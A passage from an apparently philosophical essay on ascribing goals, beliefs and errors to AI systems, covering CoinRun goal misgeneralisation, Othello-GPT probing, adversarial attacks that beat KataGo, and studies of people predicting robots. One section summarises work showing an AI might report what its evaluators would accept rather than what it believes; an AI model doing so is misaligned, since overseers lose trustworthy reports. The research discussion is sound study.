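*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) objects that this approach considers only what a system actually does, so a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe could count as an agent trying to stop the water. The paper proposes that an agent is a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. Suppose a mouse goes right because the cheese is usually there. If the cheese is now usually on the left, the mouse will go left once it has had a chance to learn this. A thermostat will carry on as before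 if its heater is changed to cool the room.

By this test, the trained CoinRun network does not count as an agent, because it stopped changing when training ended. The training process does pass, because it produces a network that behaves differently if the coin is sometimes elsewhere during training. Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. Many philosophers have similarly held that a robot's states get much of their meaning from whatever created the robot.

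In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) score a system by how much better we can predict it if we suppose that it pursues a given goal, with whatever level of competence fits best, than if we guess at random. A mouse that has two ways to go and always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, it scores 0.19. Oddly, a mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69.

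Suppose the CoinRun agent always goes right at a fork. In training levels, where the coin is always on the right, it scores 0.69 for the goal of getting the coin and 0.69 for the goal of going right. If we put the coin on either side at random, the score for going right stays at 0.69 and the score for getting the coin falls to zero. We can tell which goal to ascribe from a handful of these new levels, but not from the training levels. However, this calculation, like the comparison of agents and devices, assumes that the agent knows where the coin is.

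### Goals and mistakes from behaviour alone

The optimistic car and the reckless car both drove into the flood, and only a change in the stakes could tell them apart. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a stronger result. They wanted to know whether a machine could work out what people want by watching them, given that people make systematic mistakes. They described a person by a goal *R* and a planner *p*, which turns the goal into behaviour π:

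*p*(*R*) = π

The planner is everything that turns a goal into behaviour, including biases, forgetfulness and false beliefs. Any behaviour is compatible with any goal, because some planner would produce that behaviour whatever the goal was. More observation would not help, because the proof already assumes that we know what the person would do in every possible state.

Preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour may not lead us to a reasonable one. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the goal and the planner. No explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour itself, because we can work out the behaviour from the explanation. But several absurd explanations are hardly longer. One gives the person no goal and a planner that just produces the behaviour. Another says she wants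 to do each thing exactly when she does it. A third says she hates everything she does and always picks the worst option. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that an explanation people would find reasonable is longer than these, because it has to include a great deal of detail about human biases.

The CoinRun agent may want to go right and choose its moves well. Reversing both the goal and the planner gives another explanation, in which the agent wants to stay on the left and always chooses the worst available move. The two explanations are about equally simple and predict the same behaviour on every possible level.

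Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need assumptions about goals or rationality that we cannot get from observation. They think people must already share some, since we often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational. Dennett's rationality assumption is one such assumption. It rules out the agent that hates going right, but the agent's behaviour gives us no evidence for the assumption. The training gives us none either, since it would preserve a network with both its goal and its planner reversed as readily as one with neither reversed. Apart from convention, only the network's internal workings could favour the sensible explanation.

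### The next new situation

Rohin Shah raised his objection about new situations in a comment on jbkjr's essay, with the usual case for worrying about AI in mind. In that case, a system will one day do something disastrous that it has never done before, because it has the wrong goal. If having a goal only means that the intentional strategy has predicted the system's behavior well so far, it gives us no reason to expect anything so new. Shah thought the argument needed something else, such as details of the mechanism, experimental trends or an analysis of what training tends to produce.

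CoinRun is a small example of the problem he described. "It wants the coin" would have predicted the agent's behavior on all 100,000 training levels, but it failed as soon as the coin moved. "It wants to go right" still predicted what the agent did next, even at the passable wall, so the intentional stance did not fail altogether. But an observer would have had no reason to prefer that goal based on the training levels alone.

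Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out when an agent's past behaviour is enough to predict what it will do. They assumed that we know the agent's goal, that it correctly predicts the effects of its actions in its training environment, and that it does what it expects to work best. One of their examples is a medical AI that chooses between treatments A and B. In the data, 40% of patients have a certain blood pressure. A works for all of these patients and B for half. Doctors now give everyone a drug that produces this blood pressure.

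The AI has no data on how the other 60% would respond if their blood pressure were changed. It may believe that B would work for all of them and A for none. It would then expect A to work for 40% of patients overall and B for 80%, and choose B. If it believes the reverse, it will expect A to work for everyone and B for only 20%, and choose A. Both beliefs fit everything it has done so far. But suppose 70% of patients had this blood pressure to begin with. Even if its beliefs were the least favourable to A, the AI would expect A to work for 70% and B for 65%. We could then predict that it would choose A without knowing what it believes about the rest.

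So we can use an ascription based on an agent's past behaviour to predict what it will do in a new situation, if that situation is similar enough to the old ones. Bellot and colleagues also proved that if we know only that something has changed, and not how, we cannot rule out any choice the agent might make. When the agent may have learned a substitute for the intended goal, as in CoinRun, we can predict even less.

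In reply, jbkjr called for extra assumptions about how the system works or what its training favours. These would support the intentional stance rather than replace it. Shah agreed. The best evidence that such assumptions can succeed came five years later.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 networks to find an object of a particular shape and colour in a maze. Most then had a second stage of training with another object. The researchers put each agent in new mazes with two objects to choose from, and recorded which it reached first. Nothing in the training had determined what it should do there, so it might have behaved erratically. They gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that the agent would prefer object A to object B with probability

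1 / (1 + *e*^−(score of A − score of B))

They calculated the scores from three quarters of the pairs. In 89.73% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often.

More importantly for Shah's objection, they could also predict an agent's choices from its training history, without first watching it choose. They used a larger group of 298 agents, some of which had trained with a second object in the maze that gave no reward. A single model, with 57 adjustable numbers for the whole group, simulated how each stage of training changed what an agent valued. When they fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the preferences of agents with two. Goals from the first stage often persisted after the second, so ascribing only the most recent goal would have led to worse predictions.

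This is the kind of knowledge Shah asked for, and the prediction based on it is still about what the agent will prefer. That prediction may not hold for other systems. In Brown and Young's mazes, shape usually mattered more than colour. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem, which matched in colour, 89% of the time. Brown and Young also used only one type of network and one kind of task, and they trained each agent only once.

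Their model also leaves open whether an agent wants the wrong object or mistakes it for the right one. It calculates an object's value as

φ · *Sw*

where φ lists the object's features, *w* records what training has taught the agent to value, and *S* allows for some features being easily confused. Suppose that an agent has learned to value crosses at 10, and that *S* counts a plus sign as 0.3 of a cross. The plus sign is then worth 3. We can say that the agent recognises the plus sign and wants it a little, or that it takes the plus sign to be partly a cross and wants crosses a lot. The multiplication comes out the same.

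The same uncertainty affects systems that answer questions. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, imagine training an AI to report on the weather from instrument readings. Its developers can check what it says about rainfall, but they have no readings for sunshine. An AI that reports what it believes and one that says what its evaluators would accept as true can earn the same reward throughout training, even if the evaluators never make a mistake. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an AI that reports what it believes. If the AI later says that the sun was shining on a cloudy day, it may be wrong about the weather, or it may know about the clouds and be saying what its evaluators would accept.

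## Board-game programs and what their internal states add

If an AI that reports what it believes and one that says what its evaluators would accept can behave identically throughout training, researchers can distinguish them only by their internal states. Board games are a good place to test how much researchers can learn from internal states, because the rules determine exactly what is true of a position and everything the program computes can be recorded.

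### A belief that is nowhere in the code

In "A Cure for the Common Code?", his review of a book by Fodor, Dennett recalls hearing the designer of a chess program criticise a rival program by saying, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The ascription was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. The program contained many explicit representations, but none of them meant anything like "I should get my queen out early".

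Suppose a program scores positions partly by counting the squares its pieces can move to. A queen clear of its own pawns can reach more squares than any other piece, so the program tends to bring it out, even though nobody wrote a rule about queens. On the pattern reading, the designer's remark is still true, because the tendency is real and an opponent can exploit it. On the inner-state reading, the remark is false if that reading requires a state with the same content as the remark.

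We could still learn from the code, but not from the remark, that this program leaves its queen on its starting square when the position is so cramped that the queen would gain no squares by moving. Someone who knew only that the program likes to bring its queen out would expect it to try to do so even then.

Fodor replied in *Psychosemantics* (1987) that the example was consistent with his view. He argued that a program's rules can be implicit in how it works, but that it has to represent explicitly whatever the rules apply to. The rival program may have had no sentence about when to move its queen, but something in it must have recorded where the queen was. This seems right for ordinary chess programs, and it matters for misrepresentation because most mistakes concern particular things. The claim "It thinks its queen is safe on that square" concerns one position at one moment, and it is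 much harder to see how it could be true if nothing in the program stood for the queen, the square or the danger.

### A machine that looks everything up

In his 1981 paper "Psychologism and Behaviorism", the philosopher Ned Block described a machine with nothing of the kind inside it. Its programmers write down every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour. Each time a person types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and sends back the next line. It would converse as well as its programmers, but Block thought it no more intelligent than a toaster. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on how the system produces it.

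A board-game version would be a machine with a table listing a legal reply to every possible sequence of moves. We could predict the machine's moves by working out the position and which moves were legal, as we would with a person. But the machine never works out the position. If two sequences of moves lead to the same board, the table has a separate entry for each, and correcting one does not change the other. If a misprint made the machine place a piece on an occupied square, we could say that it took the square to be empty, but we would then wrongly expect it to make other mistakes about that square.

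Block's argument requires only that such a machine be possible, not that anyone could build it, because he was attacking the claim that behaving intelligently is all there is to being intelligent. With ten choices at each of sixty turns, a game can go in 10⁶⁰ ways, and that number matters more to an engineer. If a program handles far more positions than it could store, she knows that it isn't looking them all up, but not what it is doing instead.

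### A board that nobody programmed

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, investigated this with Othello, a game in which two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. A move can change discs in several directions, so the list of moves does not directly show who holds a given square.

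Othello-GPT is a network trained to predict the next move in a game of Othello from the moves so far. It has the same design as a small language model, with eight layers and about 25 million parameters. Its training data was 20 million games of random legal moves, written as lists of squares such as C5 and D6. The data included no rules and no description of the board or of which squares are next to each other.

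The network's first choice of move was illegal 0.01% of the time in games that were not in its training data, compared with 93.29% before training. To check that it had not simply memorized games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any of the games that open on C5, one of the four possible first moves. This copy's first choice was illegal 0.02% of the time on the ordinary test games, including those that opened on C5.

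They then used probes to look for the board. A probe is a small model trained to read a given fact out of a network's internal activity, in this case whether a square was black, white or empty. The best probes misclassified 1.7% of squares. Probes trained the same way on a network with random weights misclassified more than 25%, so most of the accuracy came from what Othello-GPT had learned and not from the probes themselves.

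An accurate probe shows only that someone could work out the board from the network's activity. To test whether the network used this internal board, Li and colleagues adjusted the activity in small steps until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour. They did the same in each later layer, because those layers would otherwise have partly restored the original board. If the network used the internal board, its moves should then be legal on the altered board and not on the real one.

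If the altered board allowed eight legal moves, for example, the researchers took the network's eight likeliest moves and counted how many were illegal on that board, plus how many legal ones were missing. Over 1,000 positions, the count averaged 0.12, compared with 2.68 when they left the network alone. On 1,000 boards that no sequence of legal moves can produce, and for which a lookup table has no entries, the count fell from 2.59 to 0.06. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the discovery to hearing something call out legal moves and then finding that it has laid out the game in two sorts of seeds. In this comparison, what Li and colleagues did was like moving a seed and hearing the next calls change to match.

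### What later work found

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that Othello-GPT mainly records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, rather than whether it is black or white. Li and colleagues had trained their linear probes to detect the wrong content, colour. Because those probes were wrong about more than 20% of squares, they thought the network stored the board in a complicated form. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were right about up to 99.6% of squares, compared with about 75% for "black", "white" and "empty". Nanda and colleagues could then flip a disc in the network's representation of the board by adding a single direction to its activity, and this worked about as well as the earlier method.

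A recheck three years later, *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), supports the change. It compares each probe with a baseline that uses where the players placed their discs but ignores every later change of colour. The linear probe for black and white does worse than this baseline, so its accuracy is no evidence that the network keeps track of captures. The linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" achieves 92% of the possible improvement over the baseline.

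In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven other language models on Othello, including versions of Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. They recovered the board from these networks too, with up to 99% accuracy.

Other results suggest that the internal board is only part of how such networks choose moves. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, Othello-GPT often has the right moves in an earlier layer than the one where a probe can first read the whole board correctly. This seems not to fit the common two-step description, which *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) also gives, that the network updates its board and then uses it to find the legal moves. Late in the game, most of the empty squares may be legal moves, so a shortcut could work well. Yet editing the internal board still changed the moves in these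 late positions, with an average error of 0.112. The network seems to use the board and the shortcuts together.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested what a trained network carries over to a new task. They gave every board a random label, 0 or 1, trained the network further on a few labelled examples, and checked how it labelled the rest. A network that generalises from the state of the board should give the same label to two sequences of moves that lead to the same board, and should often give different labels to different boards. Their Othello networks grouped positions more by which moves were legal next than by the full board. Such a network may therefore treat two boards that differ in one corner but allow the same moves as much the same when it learns a new task.

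Performance also depends on the training data. Li and colleagues trained a second network on about 112,000 championship games, and its first choice of move was illegal 5.17% of the time. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reports that Keyon Vafa and others found in 2024 that a network trained on championship games may accept a move after one opening and reject it after another that leads to the same board. The network also produced mostly invalid games once a small fraction of its moves had been replaced with other legal ones. A lookup table with separate entries for each sequence of moves would behave the same way.

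Even the network trained on random games is less reliable than its top choices suggest. Cao and colleagues added up the probability it gives to all illegal moves and found that the total rises during a game, reaching 7.1% at move 58.

### An illegal move on a false board

When Othello-GPT does choose an illegal move, we could say that it was wrong about the board, or that it was right about the board and chose badly. Suppose it is the network's turn, its opponent holds C6 and D6, and E6 is empty. No line from E6 offers a capture, so playing there is illegal. But if the network's internal board shows C6 as "mine", then on that board a disc on E6 would trap D6, and the move would be legal. The illegal move is then a sensible choice based on a mistake about the board.

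This is a false belief of the kind Dennett's procedure would ascribe, and a probe can check for it. We could also test for it in the network's moves. If the network represents C6 as holding its own disc, its choices should include any other move that such a disc would make legal. If we correct C6 on the internal board and change nothing else, E6 should drop out of its choices.

The last test comes from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*. She proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activity represents a property: the pattern carries information about the property, the system uses that information for its task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property. Many philosophers accept these conditions in some form, and Harding aims to turn them into experiments, not to offer a complete theory.

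Researchers can test for information with a probe. If *Z* is the property and *h* the activity, the information that *h* carries about *Z* is

*I*(*Z*; *h*) = *H*(*Z*) − *H*(*Z* | *h*)

where *H*(*Z*) is our uncertainty about the property and *H*(*Z* | *h*) is what remains once we know the activity. Suppose that a disc is equally likely to be "mine" or "yours", which is one bit of uncertainty. If a probe always gives its answer a probability of 99%, and is right that often, it leaves only 0.08 bits. The activity therefore carries at least 0.92 bits, and a better probe might find more.

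To test whether a system uses some information, researchers erase it, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the output gets worse as expected. Harding considers a language model that has to continue "the man with the children" with a verb and gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If the model used a record of whether the subject was singular, erasing that record should bring both verbs to about 50%. If the model switched to "was", the researchers would have disturbed something else.

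To test for misrepresentation, researchers correct the record and see whether the output improves. In one of Harding's examples, a model wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. A researcher suggests that the model misclassified "waltzes" as a verb. If so, changing the record for that word to "noun" should make the model more likely to accept the sentence. If the judgment stays the same, the mistake came from somewhere else.

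Othello-GPT does well on the first two criteria, although Li and colleagues swapped colours instead of erasing them. Their edits also show that the third can be met, because after an edit the network's internal board no longer matched the game in progress, and its moves fit the edited board. But Li and colleagues introduced that error themselves. To explain one of the network's own illegal moves by a false board, we would need to find an error that was already there and show that correcting it removes the illegal move.

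*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) calls the third criterion redundant for its own purposes, and *Representation in large language models* (2025) omits it, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything by itself. This dispute is about what counts as a representation. Anyone who explains a particular failure by a false representation still needs Harding's test or something like it.

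Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, examined whether networks make illegal chess moves because they misrepresent the board. They trained 24 networks on lists of moves. In ordinary games, those with the most training data chose legal moves at least 99.75% of the time. They then had the networks play against opponents designed to make them fail. One opponent always chose the legal move that made the board decoded by a probe as wrong as possible. If misrepresenting the board were the main cause of illegal moves, this opponent should have been effective at producing them, and most of those illegal moves should have been legal on the decoded board.

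Neither was true for the better networks. This opponent was sometimes less successful than one that played the moves the network itself rated most probable. Among networks trained on the largest collections of games, only 2% to 19% of illegal moves were legal on the decoded board, compared with 26% to 58% for networks trained on half a million games. The poorly trained networks may therefore often have misrepresented the board, whereas most of the better networks' illegal moves were also illegal on their own decoded boards.

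One could compare this with the robotaxi in San Antonio, which seems to have detected the flood and driven into it anyway. But Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the decoded board has little to do with how these networks choose moves. When they trained networks to report the board as well as predict moves, the networks became hardly any better at avoiding illegal moves. They also calculated which changes in a network's activity would improve the decoded board and which would improve its choice of move, and the two sets of changes were almost unrelated.

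This doesn't overturn the Othello results. Balogh and Jelasity read the board from the last layer, just before the network produces its move, and the network might already have used an internal board by then. In Othello-GPT too, the board is harder to read from the last layer (4.6% error) than from the one before (1.7%). A probe in the middle of the chess networks might have found a board that guides their moves. But finding a board with a probe isn't enough to show that the network uses it.

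### What makes the inner board wrong

To say that the record for C6 is false, we have to assume that it means "this disc is mine". The probe can't justify that assumption, because researchers trained it to match the real board as closely as possible. Where the record and the board disagree, the probe shows only that the match is imperfect.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, and the philosopher Steve Petersen discuss the disjunction problem in a dialogue, *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*. An image network might have an activation that stands for horses but is also set off by a cow at night. Researchers who look for an activation that occurs when and only when there is a horse will not find one. They may conclude that this activation stands for "horse or cow at night", when in fact it stands for horses and the network has made a mistake. Under that label, the network's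 response to the cow would count as correct. Wentworth and Petersen argue that no method based only on correlation can solve this problem.

*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues 2026) gives an example of why representing something takes more than carrying information about it. Someone who puts on glasses that flip the image entering her eyes will reach to the left for a cup on her right. Her brain states carry as much information about the cup as before, since anyone who knew about the glasses could work out where it was. If carrying information were enough, her visual system would have made no error. She gets the location wrong because the rest of her brain uses those states as though the cup were on the left.

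Wentworth and Petersen suggest that training could supply the missing standard of error, as natural selection does in teleosemantics. If training shaped an activation to occur when horses were present, then it represents horses, even when it occurs without one. This gives a reasonable answer for Othello-GPT. Whether a move is legal depends on who holds the squares, so a record of C6 helped the network in training when it matched the disc actually there. Wentworth was not sure this was the right approach, but thought it at least dealt with error, which correlation alone did not.

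Readers pointed out in the comments that training may never have included a cow at night, in which case nothing selected against responding to one. One reader proposed judging the activation by whether future experience would correct it, which is close to Buckner's account. Another doubted that training puts pressure on individual parts of a network, since it rewards only what the whole network does. The results of Vafa and colleagues strengthen this worry. Othello-GPT's training rewarded legal moves, so if two boards allow the same moves, the reward does not distinguish them at that point in the game.

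Another reply is that an error is a bad prediction. Someone who mistakes a cow for a horse at night expects to see a horse when she shines a torch on it, and she is wrong. If she instead expected brown fur or black-and-white patches with equal probability, "horse or cow at night" would accurately describe what she thought. The commenter who proposed this wanted perceptions to be right or wrong even when they don't affect survival, as when somebody confuses a star with a comet.

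The two accounts can disagree about Othello-GPT. Suppose its record of C6 is wrong, but no possible move depends on who holds C6. The record is false on the training account, but on the prediction account the network has made no mistake yet, because all its predictions are correct. A defender of the prediction account could say that the record would lead to a bad prediction if some other disc were different, and an engineer would probably want to count it as a mistake for that reason. But then she needs to know how the network would use the record in other positions, which she can't learn from its moves in this one.

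### A Go program that was sure it was winning

In Go, players place stones to surround territory, and they capture an opponent's group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, an open-source program that plays Go far better than any human, outputs an explicit estimate of its chance of winning before each move. It receives the complete position as input, so unlike Othello-GPT it cannot lose track of which stones are where.

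In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, first released in 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program only to beat KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, without playing Go well. It let KataGo form a ring of stones around a small group, then slowly surrounded the ring from outside. KataGo played elsewhere until it was too late to save the ring. The method was simple enough for people to learn. In early 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, used it to beat a KataGo program in 14 of 15 games, without computer help during play.

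We can explain these losses by saying that KataGo took the ring to be safe. This is about as good as an ascription of error from behaviour can be. The belief is false given only the position and the rules. Ascribing it also lets us predict that KataGo will ignore the threat wherever the ring is on the board and whatever the surrounding stones look like. Pelrine could rely on this prediction without knowing anything about the network's activity.

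KataGo's estimates of its chances of winning support the same explanation. It often rated its position as winning until shortly before it lost the ring. A player who knew the ring was in danger and didn't care, like the reckless car in the flood, would have given a low estimate and carried on. One loss does not refute an estimate of 99%, just as one flood did not refute the optimistic car's estimate. But when KataGo gives such estimates in hundreds of similar positions and loses nearly all of them, the estimates are wrong for positions of that kind.

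However, KataGo learned to make these estimates from games against itself, in which neither side was likely to attack a ring in this way or to defend it. If the estimate is of how often KataGo would win from that position against another copy of itself, 99% might have been correct, even as KataGo was about to lose to Pelrine. On Millikan's account the estimate is still false, because KataGo uses it to choose moves against whoever it is playing. KataGo also predicts which player will control each point at the end of the game. If it predicts that it will control the ring's points and the opponent then captures the ring, that prediction is harder to reinterpret as correct.

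The network's internal workings might explain how far the mistake extends. KataGo's developer, David Wu, has suggested that the network judges whether a group is safe by passing information from each stone to its neighbours. In a ring, that information could travel all the way round and be counted again as new evidence. If so, KataGo should misjudge other loops, including ones that nobody has yet used to attack it, and do better with equally large groups that do not form a loop.

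Wu added positions of this kind to KataGo's training, which helped against the original attack. Tom Tseng and colleagues then tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2025): training on constructed positions, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of network. Some of these defences stopped known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained attacker, and most of the attacks that worked reliably were again variations on the ring. A program that learns to handle every ring it has been shown may therefore still not have learned what makes a ring safe.

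### When to believe the inside

The lack of a matching internal state is no reason to withdraw a remark like the one about the queen, which describes a tendency of the whole program and does not imply that the program contains a sentence about queens. Evidence about the program's internal states can still limit where the remark applies, for instance by showing that the tendency will disappear in cramped positions.

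Explaining a single move by a particular false belief is different. Suppose one of the chess networks moves a bishop through an occupied square. From its behaviour, we would say that it took the square to be empty, but a probe detects a piece there in the network's internal board. Whether we should withdraw the ascription depends on whether the network uses the board that the probe reads. Balogh and Jelasity's results suggest that their networks mostly don't, so the probe would give us little reason to change our minds. The network might have another record of the square that does guide its moves, or none at all.

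If editing the decoded square reliably changed the network's moves, as it does in Othello-GPT, I would trust the probe over the behaviour. I would conclude that the network had represented the square correctly, and look for the fault in how it chooses moves. I would not yet trust the illegal-move detectors that Cao and colleagues built in the same way, because their work left open whether changing the network's activity would change what the network does. The detectors use that activity to identify game records that contain an illegal move, but they are not very reliable. Given one illegal move and one legal one, the basic detector ranks them correctly about 68% of the time, and the best version about 75%.

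Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers who look at internal states still need to study behaviour, both to find out what needs explaining and to narrow down which mechanisms could produce it. The Othello edits are convincing only because the program's moves then changed as one would predict from the altered board. Attackers found KataGo's error about rings by playing against the program, and without those games nobody would have known to look for it.

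If we opened a program and found Block's lookup table, we should stop attributing its illegal move to a mistake about the board, even if that explanation had seemed natural. The table would also have to be repaired differently. Correcting a false record of C6 in Othello-GPT should fix every move that depended on that record in that position, whereas someone repairing the table would have to find and correct each bad entry separately.

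## People predicting what a robot will do

A pedestrian at a crossing can't examine the internal states of an approaching driverless car, as researchers can with Othello-GPT. She has a few seconds to guess what the car has detected and what it will do. If the intentional stance is useful with robots, it should help her do this. In *The Intentional Stance Toward Robots*, Thellman and Ziemke (2019) pointed out that hardly anyone had tested whether it does.

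They separated four questions that researchers often confused: whether robots have minds, whether people think they do, which mental states people ascribe to them, and whether doing so helps people predict what robots will do. There was plenty of evidence that people ascribe mental states to robots, but very little about whether it helps with prediction. The answers to these questions can easily differ. For example, someone watching Donald Duck chase the chipmunks who stole his popcorn will say that he is angry and wants it back, although she knows that a cartoon has no mind.

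### Explaining a driverless car

Petrovych, Thellman and Ziemke (2018), in *Human Interpretation of Goal-Directed Autonomous Car Behavior*, showed 49 people pictures of a car in eight everyday situations, such as giving way at a crossing, with a short description of each. Twenty-six of them saw a driver at the wheel, and the other 23 saw an empty driver's seat. Everyone rated how intentional the car's behaviour was on a seven-point scale, and how plausible seven kinds of cause were, including a conscious goal, a temporary state and something in the surroundings.

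On average, people rated the car's behaviour about as intentional with a driver (4.32) as without one (4.42). Their ratings of causes differed significantly in only three of more than fifty comparisons, about as many as chance alone would produce, though one of the three differences was large. People did rate undesirable behaviour as more intentional without a driver (3.71 against 2.97).

Participants agreed with one another less about the driverless car than about the car with a driver. On a measure where 1 means perfect agreement, agreement on how intentional the behaviour was came to 0.96 with a driver and 0.80 without. Agreement on whether something in the surroundings had caused the behaviour fell from 0.64 with a driver to roughly zero without. The gap may be wider than these figures show, since only 17 of the 23 people in the driverless group said they had noticed that nobody was driving.

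People describe a driverless car's behaviour in much the same terms as a human driver's, but they agree less about which description fits. The study didn't ask participants to predict anything, so it doesn't show whether people who agree on why a car stopped can also predict when it will start again.

### Where will the robot point?

Thellman and Ziemke proposed using false beliefs to test whether ascribing beliefs to a robot helps people predict what it will do. If a robot correctly believes that a ball is in the left basket, an observer can predict where the robot will look just by knowing where the ball is. If the robot's belief is false, the observer has to consider what the robot believes. Dennett outlined a test of this kind in 1978, in a commentary on whether chimpanzees understand minds, and psychologists later turned it into a standard experiment with children.

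In *Do You See what I See?*, Thellman and Ziemke (2020) showed 155 people videos of Pepper, a humanoid robot, and studied their predictions of what it would do. Pepper faced two baskets, one of which held a ball. Someone drew a curtain in front of the robot and silently moved the ball to the other basket. An experimenter then asked Pepper where the ball was, and it answered by pointing. The researchers tracked the viewers' eyes, and if a viewer glanced at one of the robot's arms before it moved, they counted the glance as a prediction.

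With a blackout curtain, 11 of the 13 viewers who made a prediction expected Pepper to point to the basket where the ball had been. They evidently assumed Pepper couldn't see through the cloth. With a transparent shower curtain, four expected it to point to the old basket and six to the new one, so they were divided on whether Pepper could see through plastic.

In another version, the baskets made distinctive noises behind the blackout curtain, so a person could have worked out by listening that the ball had moved. Thellman and Ziemke conclude that all eight viewers who made a prediction assumed that Pepper had worked this out. But they also report that all eight looked at the arm on the side of the old basket, which by their description of the test would mean the viewers assumed Pepper had not worked it out. One of these statements must be a mistake, so this result is weak evidence that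 people expect robots to hear as they do.

Viewers' predictions improved with practice. The two silent groups watched five trials in which Pepper did what they would least expect. It always found the ball behind the blackout curtain and never behind the transparent one. Viewers predicted correctly 26% of the time on the first trial, 64% on the second, and about 70% on the rest.

The researchers describe this as people taking into account what the robot can perceive, but there is a simpler explanation. The ball switched baskets on each trial, so Pepper's answers alternated between arms. A viewer could have learned that the arms take turns, or that this robot always picks the empty basket, without thinking about what Pepper had seen. Leaving the ball in place on one trial would help separate these explanations. A viewer who thinks Pepper can't see through the plastic should then expect a correct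 answer, because its old information is still true, while a viewer who has learned that it picks the empty basket should expect a wrong one.

Telling people about the robot's senses did not clearly improve their predictions. In a last experiment, before each video, 32 people read a sentence about what the robot could or could not perceive, and 33 people did not. Those who read the sentence got 24 of 38 predictions right (63%), and the others got 16 of 36 (44%). The difference was not statistically significant overall, although the sentence helped significantly when it said that the robot could see through things that people can't. With so few predictions, a real benefit of this size could easily have gone undetected.

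The numbers are small throughout because, in a typical trial, only about 38% of viewers glanced at either arm in time. The experiments used videos of only one type of robot.

### Good reasoning about the wrong eyes

In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers as Wang, Phatak and colleagues (2026), in *Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality*, a robot was tidying the middle of a table. A person sitting at the right-hand end had left a cup at the left-hand end and asked the robot to pass it. Someone taking the intentional stance would reason roughly like this:

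1. The cup is in plain view, so the robot knows where it is.
2. The robot wants to do what it has been asked.
3. It will therefore reach to the left.

The first step is false, although the conclusion follows from it. People can see across more than 180 degrees, whereas a robot's camera typically covers less than 60. Pepper's covers 54.4 degrees, so from a metre away it takes in only about a metre of table. The robot had not turned its head and had no record of the cup. If it now starts its search on the right, that is sensible for a robot that does not know where the cup is.

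Dennett's working rule for ascribing beliefs does not help an observer work out which truths a system's experience has made available to it, because that depends on the system's sensors. We rarely notice this with other people because their eyes are like ours. With a robot, an observer who is wrong about the sensors will ascribe the wrong belief, and reasoning carefully from that belief will lead her more reliably to the wrong prediction. She may then mistakenly conclude that the robot is stupid or doesn't want to help.

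Wang and colleagues measured how often people misjudge what the robot Pepper can see. They had 41 people build a model aeroplane with parts and tools from a table in front of Pepper. For each object, the builders asked Pepper for it if they thought the robot could see it, and otherwise said they would fetch it themselves. Their headsets could add markers to the scene to show how far Pepper's view extended.

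| What showed the limits of Pepper's view | Correct guesses | Average confidence, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66% | 5.7 |
| Blocks beside its eyes | 71% | 5.3 |
| Panels running from its eyes to the table | 81% | 6.2 |
| Deeper eye sockets | 85% | 5.6 |
| Blocks on the table | 95% | 5.9 |

Two or three of the four objects were always in view, so someone who assumed that Pepper could see the whole table would have been right about 63% of the time. Without the markers, the builders did only slightly better, at 66%, and they were about as confident as they were with the markers, when they were nearly always right.

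The markers also misled four builders, who misunderstood the panels meant to block off the areas Pepper couldn't see. Some took the panels for beams of vision and concluded that Pepper could see only what was inside them.

The intentional stance alone seems unable to correct people's mistakes about what a robot can perceive. Thellman and Ziemke imagine three robots on a busy street. One can detect people behind walls and vehicles, one can't see through glass, and one senses much as a person does. If a child is standing behind a parked van, an observer should expect only the first robot to slow down for her. All three may want to avoid hitting children and may be equally rational, so the observer has to learn how their perception differs by finding out how they were built or by watching them.

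### Questionnaires about the intentional stance

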